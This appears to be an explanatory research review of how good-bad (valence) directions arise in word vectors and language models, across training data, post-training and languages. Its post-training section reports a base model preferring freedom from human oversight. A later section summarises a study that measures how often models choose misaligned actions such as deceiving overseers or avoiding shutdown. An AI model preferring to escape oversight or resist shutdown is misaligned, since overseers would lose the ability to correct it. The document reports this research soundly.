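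Korchinski and colleagues also tested the idea on Wikipedia, using a standard set of 19,544 analogies involving relations such as plurals, superlatives and nationalities. When they removed the co-occurrences of the pairs that made up an analogy, such as a noun and its plural, they could still complete the analogy from the vectors almost as accurately as before. In a simulation with twelve attributes, accuracy could still be excellent after they deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise. The pattern doesn't require a word for every combination of attributes, and real languages lack words for many of them.

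The assumption that attributes act independently is harder to defend for valence. In the simplest version of the model, independent attributes have directions at right angles. In Gemma's input table, the directions for qualities such as "kind" and "beautiful" overlap, so they can't correspond to separate, independent attributes. One way to reconcile the model with this overlap is to treat valence as a single attribute that "kind" and "beautiful" share, alongside others that distinguish them. The model describes what the vectors would look like if such an attribute existed, but it doesn't show that one does.

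Valence also comes in degrees, as the ratings from 1 to 9 show, and an attribute with two values can't represent that. The analysis of years by Karkada and colleagues may fit better, because years lie along a line with two ends. In their theory, the strongest pattern runs broadly from early years to late ones, and the next strongest separates both ends of the line from the middle. If valence worked the same way, word vectors would have a main axis from bad to good and a weaker one separating very good and very bad words from neutral ones.

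### What pair counts leave out

Language models learn from far more than pairs of words. They process long stretches of text in order and predict the next token, whereas word2vec predicts neighbours on both sides. Two findings suggest that pair counts still influence them strongly. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models learned simple statistics, such as which words occur together, before more complex ones. They also compared their predictions with activations in the small model Gemma 2 2B and found the months arranged in a circle there too. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more theoretical analysis, based on a simplified model of next-token training. It describes concepts as emerging from the statistics of the training data as principal components, the kind of main pattern that the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table represent.

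Counting pairs of nearby words misses some of the evidence in human writing, however. A program that does this treats "simplistic but well-received" as a bad word near a good one, ignoring the "but" that marks the contrast. It also can't distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", because both contain the same words. A language model can use word order and conjunctions, so it has more evidence about valence to learn from than word2vec does.

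Context also changes how a model represents an ambiguous word. When Gemma read "May" by itself, the word's representation stayed out of place in the circle of months at every layer. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", this distortion faded over successive layers. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain this change. The same problem arises with "good", which has many senses. Co-occurrence may account for the word's single row in the input table, but not for how the layers separate a good person from a good knife.

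The emotion studies give a rough idea of how much pair counts leave unexplained. In Gemma 2 27B, the fixed input vectors already matched human ratings of pleasantness moderately well, and the layers improved the match. Pair counts plausibly account for much of what the input vectors contribute, but these vectors are trained together with the rest of the network, so they may encode more than pair counts. Pair counts can't explain why Claude's "terrified" vector responded to a dangerous dose of Tylenol, because that depends on what the number means for that drug. For valence, the evidence that pair counts explain even part of the direction is only a resemblance between patterns in text and patterns in vectors. Changing a model's training text and seeing whether the direction changes with it would provide stronger evidence.

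## Has the explanation from human writing been tested against its rivals?

Researchers have tested the explanation from human writing directly for word vectors, but only indirectly for large language models. The good–bad grouping has at least four other possible explanations, and each leads to a testable prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Developers put the grouping there in post-training | Base models lack it, or have it only weakly |
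| It is a by-product of word frequency, or of vectors crowding into a narrow range of directions | It weakens when researchers remove what all text has in common |
| The researchers' word lists create it | The same lists give the same result whatever text the vectors come from |
| Bad things go together in the world, and text only reports this | A word changes valence only if the thing it names changes |

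More than one of these explanations could be partly true. For example, disease causes pain and death, and people who write about disease also dislike it.

### Models without post-training

The results from GloVe, word2vec and base models such as GPT-2 rule out post-training as the only source, but they don't show how much it adds. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) measured this by comparing base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, using the same procedure as the earlier replication of Anthropic's work. The table shows how well the first two components of the emotion vectors matched human ratings.

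| Parameters | Valence, base | Valence, post-trained | Arousal, base | Arousal, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9 billion | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27 billion | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

The base models already showed most of the match with human valence ratings. Hollowell had decided in advance to count a change only if it reached 0.15, and the match with valence rose by an average of 0.056. That threshold was stricter than necessary because it ignored that both versions were tested on the same 45 rated emotions. A later analysis that accounts for this suggests the rise is real but small. The match with arousal fell, although Hollowell had predicted a rise.

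The largest model provides the clearest evidence, because Google trained the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model. Post-training could still have had some influence on the largest model's results, because Claude, a post-trained model, wrote the stories.

Other comparisons find the basic distinction in base models. Hollowell cites a 2026 study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a direction for pain in 25 models. That direction separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in base and post-trained versions.

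Post-training may have more effect on how sharply models separate individual emotions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measures this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when the examples of each emotion form a tight, separate cluster and close to 0 when the clusters overlap. Post-training raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four scores are low, and the changes go in opposite directions, so they don't show a general effect of post-training.

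### What post-training changed in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of neutral prompts and a set of emotionally difficult ones. They measured the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and the activation just before the reply. Across the emotions, the values in the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the difficult ones. Post-training changed the values in much the same way on both sets, with a correlation of 0.90 between the changes. These are some of the averages over all the prompts:

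| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Post-training made Claude gloomier and more subdued. It lowered both cheerful and hostile emotions, which Sofroniew and colleagues think may come from training Claude not to flatter users or get defensive. When a user called Claude basically perfect, the base version said it was flattered, while the post-trained version said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

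Claude's choices changed more than its representations did between the base and post-trained versions. The researchers asked both versions to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities by how often, or how strongly, each version preferred them. The base version ranked "be free from human oversight and monitoring" above "format data into tables and spreadsheets", while the post-trained version ranked it far below. The cosine similarity between the oversight activity and the "hostile" vector was almost the same in both versions, at 0.012 and 0.011. In this case, post-training seems to have changed Claude's preference without making its representation of the activity more hostile.

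The researchers took the emotion vectors from the post-trained version and assumed that they meant the same in the base version, so their comparison can't show whether post-training changed the vectors' directions. Hollowell extracted separate vectors from each version of Gemma and compared the full tables of similarities among the 171 emotions. At every model size, the tables for the base and post-trained versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

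Post-training changed how active some emotions were in Gemma, but the changes were at most weakly related to those in Claude. In the largest Gemma, "guilty", "remorseful" and "nostalgic" fell the most, while "resigned" and "docile" were among the largest increases. How active each emotion is in the assistant therefore seems to depend on the developer's post-training, while the arrangement of the emotions comes mostly from earlier training.

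### Frequency and crowding

Word frequency is a plausible rival explanation because people use favourable adjectives more often than unfavourable ones. A direction that marked only how common a word is would still put many good words at one end and many bad ones at the other. Crowding, where all vectors lean the same way, is less of a problem because it raises a word's cosine similarity to pleasant and unpleasant words alike, and the association test subtracts one similarity from the other.

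Hollowell's tests on Gemma's input table are evidence against both. Hollowell again averaged the fixed input vectors over each emotion's stories, then compared the first component before and after removing the three main directions in which emotionally neutral dialogues vary. These directions most likely reflect things like word frequency and formatting, though Hollowell didn't measure what they contain.

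If frequency or crowding produced the grouping, removing them should have weakened it. Instead, the correlation with valence rose to about 0.5 in all the models, from between 0.03 and 0.07 in those with 2 and 9 billion parameters and from 0.38 in the largest. The generic directions had been hiding the valence pattern. The removal lowered the correlation with arousal in all six models, so it doesn't raise every correlation. A stricter test would match good and bad words for frequency before looking for a direction.

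### Removing articles from the training text

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct evidence in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They removed documents from the training text and measured how the results of the association test changed. They trained GloVe vectors on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. One test was the earlier comparison of musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the other compared science and arts words with male and female words.

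An article's contribution to a test is the effect size with the article in the training text minus the effect size without it. Retraining the vectors once for every article would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the contributions. GloVe works from a table of how often words appear near each other, and removing an article subtracts its counts from the table. The new vector for a word is then approximately

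w′ ≈ w − (1/V) H⁻¹ (g′ − g)

V is the number of words in the vocabulary, g and g′ are the slopes of the program's error at the old vector, calculated with the old and new counts respectively, and H measures how sharply the error curves there. The more sharply it curves, the less the vector moves. The error curves more sharply for common words because they have more counts to fit, so removing an article affects rare words most. The formula treats everything else GloVe learns as fixed, so the researchers can calculate each word's movement separately.

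They used these estimates to choose the articles that most increased or decreased each effect, removed between 100 and 10,000 of them at a time, and trained new vectors from scratch. For instruments and weapons, the original effect size was 1.32. All ten of the chosen removals changed it significantly, and the squared correlation between the predicted and actual effect sizes was 0.997. Removing 10,000 articles at random never changed it significantly in six attempts. The association therefore depends on what particular articles contain.

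In the gender test, removing 10,000 articles, about 0.7% of the total, reduced the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. In GloVe vectors, removing just 1,000 articles reversed the effect. The vectors did about as well as before on a standard test of analogies, so the removals hadn't damaged them in general.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that the months stay in a circle after researchers delete the evidence that directly links them. Brunet and colleagues chose the articles with the largest effect on a short list of words. Many of these articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can move a rare word a long way and so change the average for the whole list. They would have much less effect on a direction that thousands of words support.

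The study also gives evidence against the idea that word lists create the grouping. Brunet and colleagues ran the same instrument and weapon test on vectors trained on Simple English Wikipedia. The effect size was only 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between training runs, so there was no clear association. Simple English Wikipedia provided only 17 million words of training text, compared with 976 million from the newspaper, so a lack of data may explain the difference. Either way, the lists didn't produce an effect by themselves, although they do influence its size, as the rare words show.

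### Words whose valence changed over time

The idea that bad things go together in the world, and that text only records this, is harder to test because models would learn the grouping from text either way. The question is whether the pattern in text comes from facts or from writers' judgements. Old texts help answer it because attitudes and usage can change while the facts stay the same.

*Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) sorted words into positive, negative and neutral for each decade of a historical collection of American English. Its method starts from a few words known to be positive or negative and spreads their labels to words with similar vectors. Over 150 years, more than 5% of the positive and negative words switched to the opposite label. More than 25% of all words changed label, but this includes moves to or from neutral, and some of those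 changes may have been small.

"Lean" became more positive as it moved towards "muscular" and away from "weak". That could partly reflect changes in the world, such as more plentiful food. "Pathetic" became more negative, which is harder to connect to any change in the world. The word once described things that moved people to pity or tenderness, and later came to express contempt. Even at a single point in time, people can call the same tax proposal "simple" or "simplistic".

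Other researchers have traced such changes differently. According to *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language* (2018), Jatowt and Duh scored each word in each period by averaging the valence of the words it appeared with, assuming that those neighbours' valence stayed the same. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) describes work by Buechel and colleagues, who made seven lists of words' emotional associations from German texts written between 1690 and 1899.

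All such methods need some words to stay stable as a reference, and researchers can't collect ratings from readers who lived in 1750. Modern readers often disagree about whether a historical text is positive or negative, according to the survey. The shifts are still good evidence that facts about the world don't determine a word's valence on their own, but they don't show how much of the overall grouping comes from facts and how much from judgement.

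### Training language models on altered text

Retraining a language model on changed text takes far more computation than retraining word vectors. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only how much the text discussed AI and whether the AI in it behaved well or badly.

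For the filtered version, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For two other versions, they used language models to write millions of documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set and badly in the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

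The researchers then gave each base model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. One action was acceptable and the other was misaligned, meaning it went against what the people in charge of the AI would want. For example, the AI might deceive them or avoid shutdown. The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

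| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. The difference persisted after post-training. When the researchers told the post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the version with unchanged text. But the version with bad examples also did better than the unchanged one, so more bad text doesn't always produce a worse assistant.

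This is strong evidence that training text can shape how a model behaves when it plays an AI, at least for small models and two-option questions. It is weaker evidence about the valence direction, which Tice and colleagues did not measure. A model could learn that AIs usually decline to deceive people without representing AI as better. The researchers have released their models, so others could check whether "AI" projects further towards the good end of the valence direction in the model trained with good examples.

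*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) comes closer to addressing how models represent concepts. Researchers trained a series of models with different amounts of toxic text (abusive or otherwise harmful language). Models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal features for it overlapped less with other features. They also produced more toxic text at first, though post-training could reduce this more easily. So the amount of toxic text affects how distinctly a model represents one kind of badness. But adding toxic text also changes the topics and vocabulary a model learns from, so valence may not have caused these differences.

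### Is the source text in general, or pair counts?

For GloVe there is no difference, because the program receives only co-occurrence counts. By removing documents from the training text, Brunet and colleagues therefore showed that changing these counts changes the associations of GloVe's vectors.

How often the test words appear together doesn't fully explain the effect. Brunet and colleagues also looked for influential documents by applying the association test directly to PMI values, with negative values set to zero. Removing the ten documents found this way from Simple Wikipedia reduced the gender effect by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten found by their own method. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only words with similar meanings.

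For language models, the evidence doesn't distinguish the effect of pair counts from the effect of everything else in the text. Hollowell divided the story topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other, using only the stories' words and ignoring their order. This worked for about 88% of the 171 emotions. The stories' vocabulary carries so much information that the emotion studies can't show whether a model needed anything more.

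The AI stories suggest that something more than pair counts may matter. Tice and colleagues designed both sets of documents to include the option that the AI rejected. The word "AI" therefore appears near "deceive" both in stories where an AI deceives its developers and in stories where it considers doing so but decides against it. The two sets still had very different effects on behaviour. However, they may also have differed in how often they used words such as "honest" and "harm", which would change the pair counts.

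None of these experiments changed only the valence statistics of a text and then measured the valence direction in a large language model, and possibly nobody has. One way would be to choose a few dozen foods and swap "delicious" with "disgusting" wherever they describe those foods, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If human writing produces the arrangement, the foods should move to the other side of the valence direction. A second version could swap "good, not bad" with "bad, not good", which has the same pair counts. If the foods still moved, pair counts could not be the whole explanation. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, but the much smaller GPT-2 already has a sentiment direction, so a first test could take fairly little computing.

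## Does the arrangement differ between languages and cultures?

Speakers of different languages write different texts, so comparing languages is a natural experiment in changing a model's training text. It can test whether every language yields a good–bad direction and whether the same things fall at the same places along it. Two languages could both have such a direction, but "solitude" could be towards the good end in one and the bad end in the other.

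Researchers have found a good–bad direction in about ten languages, and most things that are strongly good or bad lie in similar places across these languages. It is less clear whether a single model trained on many languages preserves the differences between them.

### How people in different cultures rate the same things

After his American studies, Osgood took his rating form to about 30 communities that spoke more than 20 languages. *Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning* (Osgood, May and Miron, 1975) reports the results. People in each community rated about 100 concepts on scales made from adjectives in their own language. The researchers then put the scales from all the communities into one factor analysis.

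This method tests both questions together. Suppose Finns and Japanese each have a scale that means roughly good–bad. If they put the same concepts near the good end, the two scales correlate, and the analysis assigns both to one factor. If they disagree about which concepts are good, the scales don't correlate, and the analysis gives each country its own factor. The communities shared an evaluative factor, as well as the other two factors Osgood had found in the United States. However, the researchers chose concepts that were easy to translate, which made agreement more likely.

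Cultures also agreed about some things that are neither useful nor harmful in themselves, such as colours. *A Cross-Cultural Study of the Affective Meanings of Color* (Adams and Osgood, 1973) used data on colour words from 23 cultures. Respondents rated black and grey as bad, white, blue and green as good, and red as strong and active.

Newer surveys allow word-by-word comparisons. *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) uses published valence ratings in Chinese, English, German, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, with 143 words appearing in all seven lists. The English ratings correlated at 0.94 or 0.95 with the German, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish ones, 0.91 with the Chinese and 0.87 with the Turkish. The lowest correlation between any two languages was 0.83, for Chinese and Turkish. Four trained annotators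 produced all the Chinese ratings, so some of the disagreement may come from them rather than from Chinese speakers in general.

### Words that people rate differently

The five words with the most variable ratings across the seven languages were "execution", "party", "vomit", "malaria" and "torture". The most stable included "terrific", "loyal" and "hatred". Toney-Wails and Caliskan give a variance of 0.049 for "execution" and 0.00036 for "terrific". They must have converted the ratings to a common scale, since the German one ran from −3 to 3 and most others from 1 to 9. If that scale ran from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was about 0.22 for "execution", or 1.8 points on the 1–9 scale, and about 0.02 for "terrific", or 0.15 points.

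A difference this large looks cultural, but a single translation could produce it. Suppose that six of the languages rate a word identically and the seventh rates it higher by d. The variance is then

6d²/49

Setting this to 0.049 gives d ≈ 0.63, or about 5 points on the 1–9 scale. In English, "execution" can mean killing a prisoner or carrying out a plan, and many languages have separate words for the two. If one list contained the word for carrying out a plan, that alone could account for all the variance. "Party" has the same problem, because it can mean a celebration or a political organisation.

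The other three words have no such second meaning. Their standard deviations are about 1.3 to 1.5 points, which is compatible with people in every country finding them unpleasant but differing over how unpleasant. Toney-Wails and Caliskan give vomit as an example of something that everyone agrees is unpleasant, and this can be true even though its rating is the third most variable.

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) provides a clearer case. English speakers rate "impressed" as clearly positive, while Italian speakers rate "impressionato", the usual translation, as more negative. The Italian word can also describe someone who is shaken or upset, for example by the sight of blood. Because the two words cover different ranges of experience, the difference in ratings doesn't show that Italians dislike being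 impressed. A vector for "impressionato" should reflect its unpleasant uses too.

### Do translated words mean the same thing?

Researchers can compare meanings without ratings by looking at which concepts share a word. Hungarian "hét" means both "seven" and "week", which linguists call colexification. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson et al., 2019) used colexification to compare emotion words in 2,474 languages. It built a network for each language family, linking two emotions, such as grief and regret, more closely when more of the family's languages used one word for both. The networks varied a great deal between families, though neighbouring families had more similar ones. But every family separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they activate the body. This matches the results for people's ratings, where the main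 dimension is shared but the positions of individual emotions vary.

Thompson and colleagues compared the meanings of 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages, using word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. For each concept and pair of languages, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of the concept's word in one language and recorded its cosine similarity to each. They then looked up the cosine similarities between the translated words in the other language and correlated the two lists. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations.

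Their example is "beautiful" and its French translation "beau":

| Neighbour of "beautiful" | Cosine in English | French translation | Cosine with "beau" |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | multicolore | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | aimer | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | fin | 0.20 |

The French cosines are all lower, but the correlation would still be perfect if they were all lower by the same amount. The correlation over these three neighbours alone is about 0.16 because the pattern differs. "Colourful" is the closest of the three in English, while "aimer" is the closest in French. Part of the mismatch may come from ambiguity, since "fin" can also mean "thin" or "end".

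Across all the language pairs, words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives matched best, with averages between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" averaged 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "move" 0.14. These low averages suggest less difference between languages than they seem to, because the average was only 0.53 even when Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using vectors from two different collections of text. The measure also correlated only modestly with people's judgements of how similar translated words are, at 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English.

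Languages matched better when their speakers' cultures were more alike, so the mismatches weren't just noise. The researchers measured cultural similarity using 92 non-linguistic traits, such as marriage customs and how people get their food. The link held after they accounted for geography and the historical relationships between the languages. It was strongest for words about food and drink, with a correlation of 0.29, and among the weakest for emotion words, where it wasn't statistically reliable. So emotion words differ in meaning between languages, but this study doesn't show that culture explains the differences.

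Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, trained word vectors on Wikipedia in 35 languages and on English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Relations between words on the same subject varied less across languages than relations between words on different subjects. This may matter for valence, because a general good–bad direction groups a pleasant food with a kind act and a good harvest, and so depends partly on the less stable relations between subjects. However, the study compared overall similarity, not valence. It also found that abstract meanings varied more than concrete ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no reliable effect of concreteness.

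None of these comparisons of whole meanings can show whether valence differs, because two words can have quite different neighbours and the same valence, like "puppy" and "holiday". To compare valence, researchers need a score for valence itself.

### Scoring valence one language at a time

Toney-Wails and Caliskan's test, ValNorm, provides such a score. It takes s(w), the score that the flower and insect test gave each word, and divides it by a standard deviation:

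score(w) = s(w) / standard deviation of the cosines of w with all 50 pleasant and unpleasant words

If a word has an average cosine of 0.20 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation is 0.08, its score is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.08 = 1.25. A positive score means the word is closer to the pleasant words, so the scores can show whether flowers and insects are both on the pleasant side, which the original test couldn't. The last step is to correlate the scores with people's ratings.

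For the other six languages, the researchers translated the pleasant and unpleasant words and had native speakers check them. They used vectors that other researchers had trained separately for each language on web pages and Wikipedia. The last column below repeats the comparison between people, which used the smaller set of 143 words.

| Language | Words tested | Correlation of vectors with that language's ratings | Correlation of that language's ratings with English ratings |
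|---|---|---|---|
| English | 381 | 0.87 | – |
| Portuguese | 381 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 269 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Spanish | 381 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| German | 370 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Polish | 375 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Turkish | 379 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

This is good evidence that a good–bad direction can arise from text in each of these languages. The vectors for each language were trained separately, so the pattern can't have carried over from an English model. The languages are also fairly diverse, as Chinese and Turkish are unrelated to each other and to the five European ones.

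Turkish has the lowest figure in both columns. The first column compares Turkish vectors with Turkish raters, so it doesn't measure how much Turkish values differ from English ones. Even a culture with completely different values could score 0.87. Turkish probably scores lower because there is less Turkish than English on the web, and because its words can take many endings, which leaves fewer examples of each form.

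The correlations are high partly because the 399 English words that Toney-Wails and Caliskan based the test on are mostly very pleasant or very unpleasant. A correlation also can't show whether all the words score slightly more favourably in one language than in another.

Toney-Wails and Caliskan also ran the original association test in all seven languages. The variance in effect size across languages was 0.13 for flowers and insects and 0.09 for instruments and weapons, but 0.45 for a test of whether words for science are closer to male words than to female ones. They conclude that people share valence associations widely, while associations with social groups depend on culture.

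However, a difference between languages can come from their grammar and have little to do with what their speakers believe. In Polish, words for science were closer to female words, the reverse of the usual stereotype, but most of the Polish science words are grammatically feminine. When the researchers removed the direction for grammatical gender from the vectors, the result moved towards the stereotype.

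English from different periods also gives consistent results. ValNorm scores from vectors trained on text from each decade between 1800 and 1990 correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with ratings that American students gave in the 1980s. This is compatible with the earlier finding that more than 5% of positive and negative words switched from one to the other over 150 years, because a few hundred strongly positive or negative words can keep their order while "pathetic" and a small share of other words switch.

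### Words in context

ValNorm gives each word one fixed score. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) extended it to activations, which change with the surrounding text. They put each word into four kinds of context, ran a language model on them, and calculated the same score at every layer. In the neutral setting, the word followed "This is". In the second, the context matched the word's human rating, so a very pleasant word followed "It is very pleasant to think of". In the third, the context didn't match the rating, and in the fourth, it was a random Reddit comment.

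The detailed results are for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English. In its eighth layer, the neutral, random and mismatched settings gave almost the same correlation with human ratings, so the activations mainly reflected the word itself. By the eleventh layer, the correlation was still 0.76 in the neutral setting but had dropped to 0.55 in the mismatched one, because the later layers had mixed the sentence's valence into the word's.

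Wolfe and Caliskan report that the test also works in seven languages. One of their findings about GPT-2 suggests why comparing those languages within one model would be difficult. For words with a token of their own, the correlation was already 0.70 at the start of the network. For words split into several tokens, it peaked at 0.46, in the eighth layer. Models usually split words more often in languages that make up less of their training text, so a model could appear to represent valence worse in Turkish than in English only because it splits more Turkish words.

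A few numbers in GPT-2's last layer are far larger than the rest. They reduced the correlation there to 0.32, and removing the directions they dominate raised it to 0.76. If such directions affect some languages more than others, this would look like a difference in valence in a simple comparison.

### Comparing the directions themselves

ValNorm shows that each language has a good–bad direction, but not whether the directions are the same. Researchers can't directly measure the angle between an English and a Polish direction, because the vectors come from separate training runs. The order of the dimensions is arbitrary in each run, so the first number in an English vector doesn't correspond to the first number in a Polish one.

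Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, used word vectors that other researchers had already lined up. Those researchers had started from pairs of translated words and looked for the rotation that brought the two sets of vectors closest together. A rotation leaves all the angles within a language unchanged, so it can't create a valence direction that wasn't there before. Sikora and colleagues then used human ratings to fit a direction for each language and measured the cosine between the directions. They estimated these ranges for the cosines, with 95% confidence:

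| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

All these cosines are very high for a space with hundreds of dimensions. To check that they weren't due to chance, the researchers shuffled the ratings among the words 1,000 times and refitted the directions each time. The real directions agreed significantly better than the shuffled ones for every pair of languages.

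Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is the most widely shared of the three dimensions. This holds for English and Polish, but the comparisons with French don't support it well. The ranges for valence and arousal overlap between English and French, and they are almost identical between Polish and French.

French may look more different than it is because the French list had only 993 usable words, compared with 13,541 in English and 3,584 in Polish. A direction fitted to fewer words contains more error, which lowers its cosine with everything else. If q is the cosine between a fitted direction and the one that unlimited data would give, and the errors in the two languages are unrelated, then

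measured cosine ≈ q(English) × q(French) × true cosine

If the values were 0.98 for English and 0.85 for French, which are invented numbers, a true cosine of 0.90 would be measured as 0.75, near the middle of the actual range. Fitting the English direction to 993 randomly chosen words would show how much of the gap comes from the size of the list.

The researchers also subtracted one direction from the other and looked at the words furthest along the difference. For arousal, the Polish side had words about killing and illness, and the English side had words about art, colour and sightseeing. For dominance, the Polish side had words about monarchs and warlords, and the English side had words about kitchens, meals and apologies. The differences for valence were weaker, with words about talent and education on the Polish side and words about accusations, evidence and blocking on the English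 side.

Some of these groups reflect the particular texts collected. One English group included "unblock" and "indeffed", Wikipedia editors' slang for "banned indefinitely". Other groups were made up of Polish towns, American counties or surnames from Quebec. Sikora and colleagues treat such groups as artefacts and the rest as ideas for further study. That caution seems right, since the groups about accusations and evidence could just as easily come from the kinds of articles in English Wikipedia.

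### One model, many languages

Large language models learn from text in many languages, most of it usually English. A model could represent good and bad along one direction shared by all languages and still place a concept at a different point for each language, or it could place concepts in every language about where it places them in English. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare the model with speakers of each language, as well as compare its answers across languages.

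Suppose English speakers rate some custom at 2 out of 10 and Japanese speakers rate it at 6. A model that gives 2 in both languages has lost the difference between the cultures, and one that gives 2 in English and 4 in Japanese has kept half of it. A third model that gives 2 in English and 1 in Japanese treats the languages differently, but its Japanese rating is even further from that of Japanese speakers than the first model's.

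In an early study, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) examined emotion in ChatGPT and XLM-RoBERTa, a widely used model trained on many languages. They found that XLM-RoBERTa's vectors were centred on English and that ChatGPT's answers reflected Western norms even when the prompts were in other languages.

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) measured a moral direction in German, Czech, Arabic, Chinese and English. This direction separates actions that people approve of from actions they condemn. They also gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about values such as fairness, loyalty and authority, and compared the models' answers with those of people from different countries. The models' moral leanings varied with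 the language, but not necessarily in the ways that people's opinions vary between countries.

Companies have since replaced these models, but later studies found a similar mixture. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The models' preferences sometimes differed strongly from people's, and a single model's preferences varied with the language of the prompt.

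*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) also measured moral foundations in several languages and found that scores in English differed significantly from scores in the others. The paper concludes that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms on all of them. The result shows that the models don't impose English norms on every language, but the claim that they adapt to each one needs more evidence. Hämmerl and colleagues had found that scores can differ between languages without matching the views of any language's speakers.

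*CULEMO* (2025) compares models with people more directly. It tests whether models can predict which emotion a situation would cause in a given country, after a prompt such as "You live in Mexico". Among the best results, a small model called Ministral-8B scored 72% for German culture, and GPT-4 scored 65% for Mexican culture. Models did worse on languages and cultures with little text online. The language of the prompt affected the results considerably, especially for models whose weights are public. In some examples, GPT-4 predicted the same emotion whichever country the prompt named, as one would expect if its predictions for different cultures tended towards one standard.

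These studies measure answers, which can change without any change in a model's vectors. A model might represent a custom the same way in every language and still learn to answer differently when a prompt mentions Mexico. Similarly, the base and post-trained versions of Claude had very different preferences but represented an activity in almost the same way.

### Is the direction the same inside a multilingual model?

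*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) builds a valence direction from a model's vectors for nine short emotional stories and tests whether it can sort film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers also translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian. In mT0-base, a small model trained on many languages, the directions from the translated stories sorted the reviews better than the English baseline did. The reviews are in English, so a direction found in Japanese worked on English text. This suggests that the model represents valence in a way that the two languages partly share.

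In Qwen3-4B, the same method did no better than chance on the translated stories. The paper attributes this to the model's bias towards English. That is possible, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in over a hundred languages, so it would be surprising if the model represented nothing about valence in Japanese. The method could also explain the failure, because nine stories are very little data and the best layer for finding a direction may differ between languages.

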